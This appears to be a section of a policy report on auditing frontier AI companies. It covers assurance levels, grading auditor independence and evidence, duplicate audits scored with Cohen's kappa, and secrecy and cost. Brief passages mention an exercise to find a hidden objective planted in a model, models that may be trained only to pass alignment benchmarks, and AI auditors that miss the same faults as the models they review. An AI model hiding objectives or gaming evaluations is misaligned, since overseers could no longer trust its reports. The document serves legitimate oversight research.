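Since access varies so much, readers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and their baseline for frontier AI |
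| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with evidence on all the relevant systems and processes | A view of the company's risks as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test for deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

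An auditor at AAL-1 might confirm that a released model refuses certain requests, but take the company's word that it tested the same version. An auditor at AAL-2 would look for the records of that test and also ask about models that the company uses only internally. Below AAL-4, an auditor may catch some lies but can't rule out others, so the first Illinois audits will probably have to rely partly on the company's honesty.

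An auditor's access should match the assurance level and may include the model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. METR's six days at OpenAI, without access to the main model, would be hard to place above AAL-1. The near-employee access at Anthropic could support a higher level, although Anthropic still controls the terms.

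Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. Companies change their models and software so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would periodically examine governance and other things that change slowly, do a review after each major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. If METR's October opinion had worked this way, it would have expired once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.

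### Grading independence and evidence

Extensive access doesn't help much if the auditor and the company make the same mistakes, or if the company could have altered the records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore proposes that every audit of an AI agent disclose three grades from 0 to 3.

The grade for the auditor's independence runs from a company reviewing itself to an outside body that someone else appoints and pays, with access rights it can enforce. Another grade measures how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, which matters when AI does part of the auditing, as when Claude reviewed the 9.2 million Claude transcripts. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Ghanem and Al-Bander would probably put both reviews near the bottom of this scale, because a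 model may miss the same problems as related models. The remaining grade is for evidence. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0, logs that the company controls get 1, and records that nobody could have altered or fabricated unnoticed get 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An independent auditor who has only company logs therefore still gets a low grade, because being independent doesn't help the auditor detect forged logs. Most frontier audits today would get no more than 1 under this rule.

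A formula shows why shared technology matters. Suppose the system and its auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the developer and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, 4% escape both when their misses are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape both, and with a correlation of 1, 20% do, so the auditor catches nothing the developer missed. Adding auditors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because a panel of *n* is equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That number never exceeds two when ρ is 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

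They also modelled an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and logs from the provider. In the model, the audit found 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have detected. They assumed the values behind this figure, including that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's. The figure shows how badly such an audit could perform and is not an estimate for any real company.

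Even genuine records may cover less than readers think. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which a tool took digital fingerprints of web pages, but 74 of its readings stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. Those fingerprints were authentic but described only the start of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander would make auditors declare whether a search finished, what it covered and what it left out. Readers of Anthropic's July disclosure would then have known that the count of three applied to one set of transcripts and might not hold for the rest.

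None of these grades shows whether the auditor asked the right question. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that if an audit is badly designed, a high grade indicates only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Measuring disagreement with duplicate audits

When an auditor calls a developer's testing adequate, readers can't tell whether another auditor would have agreed. The simplest way to find out is to have two teams judge the same claims from the same evidence, without seeing each other's answers.

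Suppose two auditors judge the same 50 claims from a developer's risk report. Both accept 30 and both reject eight. Each also accepts six that the other rejects. They agree on 38 of the 50 claims, or 76%.

But two auditors who both accept most claims will often agree by accident. Each accepts 36 of the 50, or 72%. If they chose at random at those rates, both would accept 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of claims and both would reject 0.28 × 0.28 = 8%, so they would agree on about 60%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

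κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The auditors' chance-corrected agreement is (0.76 − 0.597)/(1 − 0.597), or only about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 50 claims, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Kappa has a weakness of its own, because it depends heavily on how many claims the auditors accept.

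| Both accept | Both reject | Only one accepts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 12 | 76% | 0.40 |
| 19 | 19 | 12 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 38 | 0 | 12 | 76% | −0.14 |

In each row, each auditor accepts 6 of the 12 disputed claims. In the last row, the auditors agree slightly less often than chance would predict, although they both accept 38 claims. Auditors should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa. They should also say which claims they disagreed about, since a dispute over whether staff finished a training course matters less than one over whether the safeguards work.

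### From disagreements to a standard

The 12 disputed claims are the most useful result of the exercise because the auditors can work out why they disagreed. Perhaps five disputes arose because the teams interpreted a word like "adequate" differently, four because they used different numbers of attempts in a test, and three because only one team interviewed a particular engineer. The auditors could then define the word, set a minimum number of attempts, and have both teams interview the same people.

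Two new auditors would then apply the revised rules to 50 new claims, because the original pair now know each other's opinions. If the new pair both accept 32, both reject 14 and disagree about four, two in each direction, kappa is about 0.82. The rules have become more reliable in the sense accountants require of a criterion, because different auditors now reach similar results with them. If kappa stays at 0.40, the disagreement is probably about values or missing science, and better drafting won't remove it. It would help lawmakers to know this before they write the rule into law.

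Rules that lead auditors to agree can still lead them to the wrong answer. Two auditors might accept the same false claim because they trained at the same organisation or used the same model to read the logs. The organisers should therefore include some cases with known answers, to test whether auditors are right as well as whether they agree. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team that could see the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

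Someone independent of the developer has to organise duplicate audits and publish the results, because a developer that paid for its own could withhold the second report if it didn't like it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality, and that governments create an "auditor of auditors". Either the group running those assessments or the government body could run the duplicate audits.

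### Secrecy, cost and scarce auditors

The hardest practical objection is that much of the evidence has to stay secret because it could help attackers or competitors. Some redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else. The company could show particularly sensitive material to just a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. Cotra wants much more published, for reasons that go beyond checking the company. She argues that developers mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, that outside scientists can't help set standards for practices they know nothing about, and that nobody can tell a good evaluator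 from a lenient one without seeing the evidence. Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as its investigators, even though METR didn't publish all its methods.

Duplicate audits partly address the problem that the public can't see the evidence. A second team can examine the secret evidence under the same confidentiality rules, and the public can learn how often the two teams agreed. Readers would still have to trust the auditors, but they wouldn't have to rely on a single team. It also helps if the company can't suppress the result. Under the arrangement that began in October, Anthropic can redact confidential details from METR's risk analysis but can't veto its publication, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

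Auditors can limit the cost of duplication by repeating only part of the work. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random 20% of pollution readings. If a frontier audit cost $3 million, repeating a fifth of it would add roughly $600,000. That is 0.12% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the Illinois audit duty covers, which seems tolerable. A small developer below the revenue threshold might reasonably want only a check of its most important claims.

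The shortage of people is more serious than the cost, because a second team of specialists may not exist. METR had three researchers on the Hugging Face inquiry and six at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could pool their experts, but pooling them for one audit leaves fewer outsiders to repeat it. It might be better to have ordinary auditors check dates, test logs and approvals, and save the specialists for the safety argument and the most dangerous capabilities. The work of Adan and colleagues suggests that new auditors also need their own computing power and secure access to models, or they will only contribute to other people's audits.

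### False reassurance

An audit can make a company look safer than it is, especially when the auditor is well known. SE Gyges writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The October review is some evidence against that, since a reviewer trying to reassure the public would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". But a headline writer could have written only "METR agrees risk is low", and many readers would have read no further.

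Auditors could make their opinions harder to misuse by saying why they reached a conclusion and when it expires in the same sentence as the conclusion, as in "risk is low until the company has a more capable model, mainly because current models are too weak". They could also state the assurance level beside it and refuse to let a company quote the conclusion alone. Companies will still try to do so, and an auditor who depends on a company for access may be slow to complain. Without an audit, though, the public would have only the company's own account, which is usually at least as reassuring.

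### Fixing a standard too early

Even good auditors can agree on the wrong measure. If legislators had set a hacking test like the UK's Zero Energy network as the legal standard in early 2026, it would have stopped distinguishing between the best models within the year. Developers also know what to optimise for when a test is fixed, and Cotra notes that it is hard to know whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

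This is the best argument for the flexibility that developers want. Dario Amodei made a version of it in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic's record. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin objected that the latest version of the company's safety framework had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei said the changes were necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that discovers a new danger shouldn't have to keep running last year's test while it waits for permission to run a better one. But the same freedom lets a company drop a commitment just as it becomes hard to keep, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is responding to a new danger or avoiding a commitment.

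A standard could let auditors choose their methods but specify what they must disclose, such as the version of the model, the number of attempts, the evidence they couldn't see and their reasons. Developers and auditors could change a test at any time if they ran the old one alongside the new one for one more round. Suppose a developer's score for dangerous behavior falls from 12% to 4% in the year it adopts a new test. If the old test still gives 11%, most of the drop came from changing the test.
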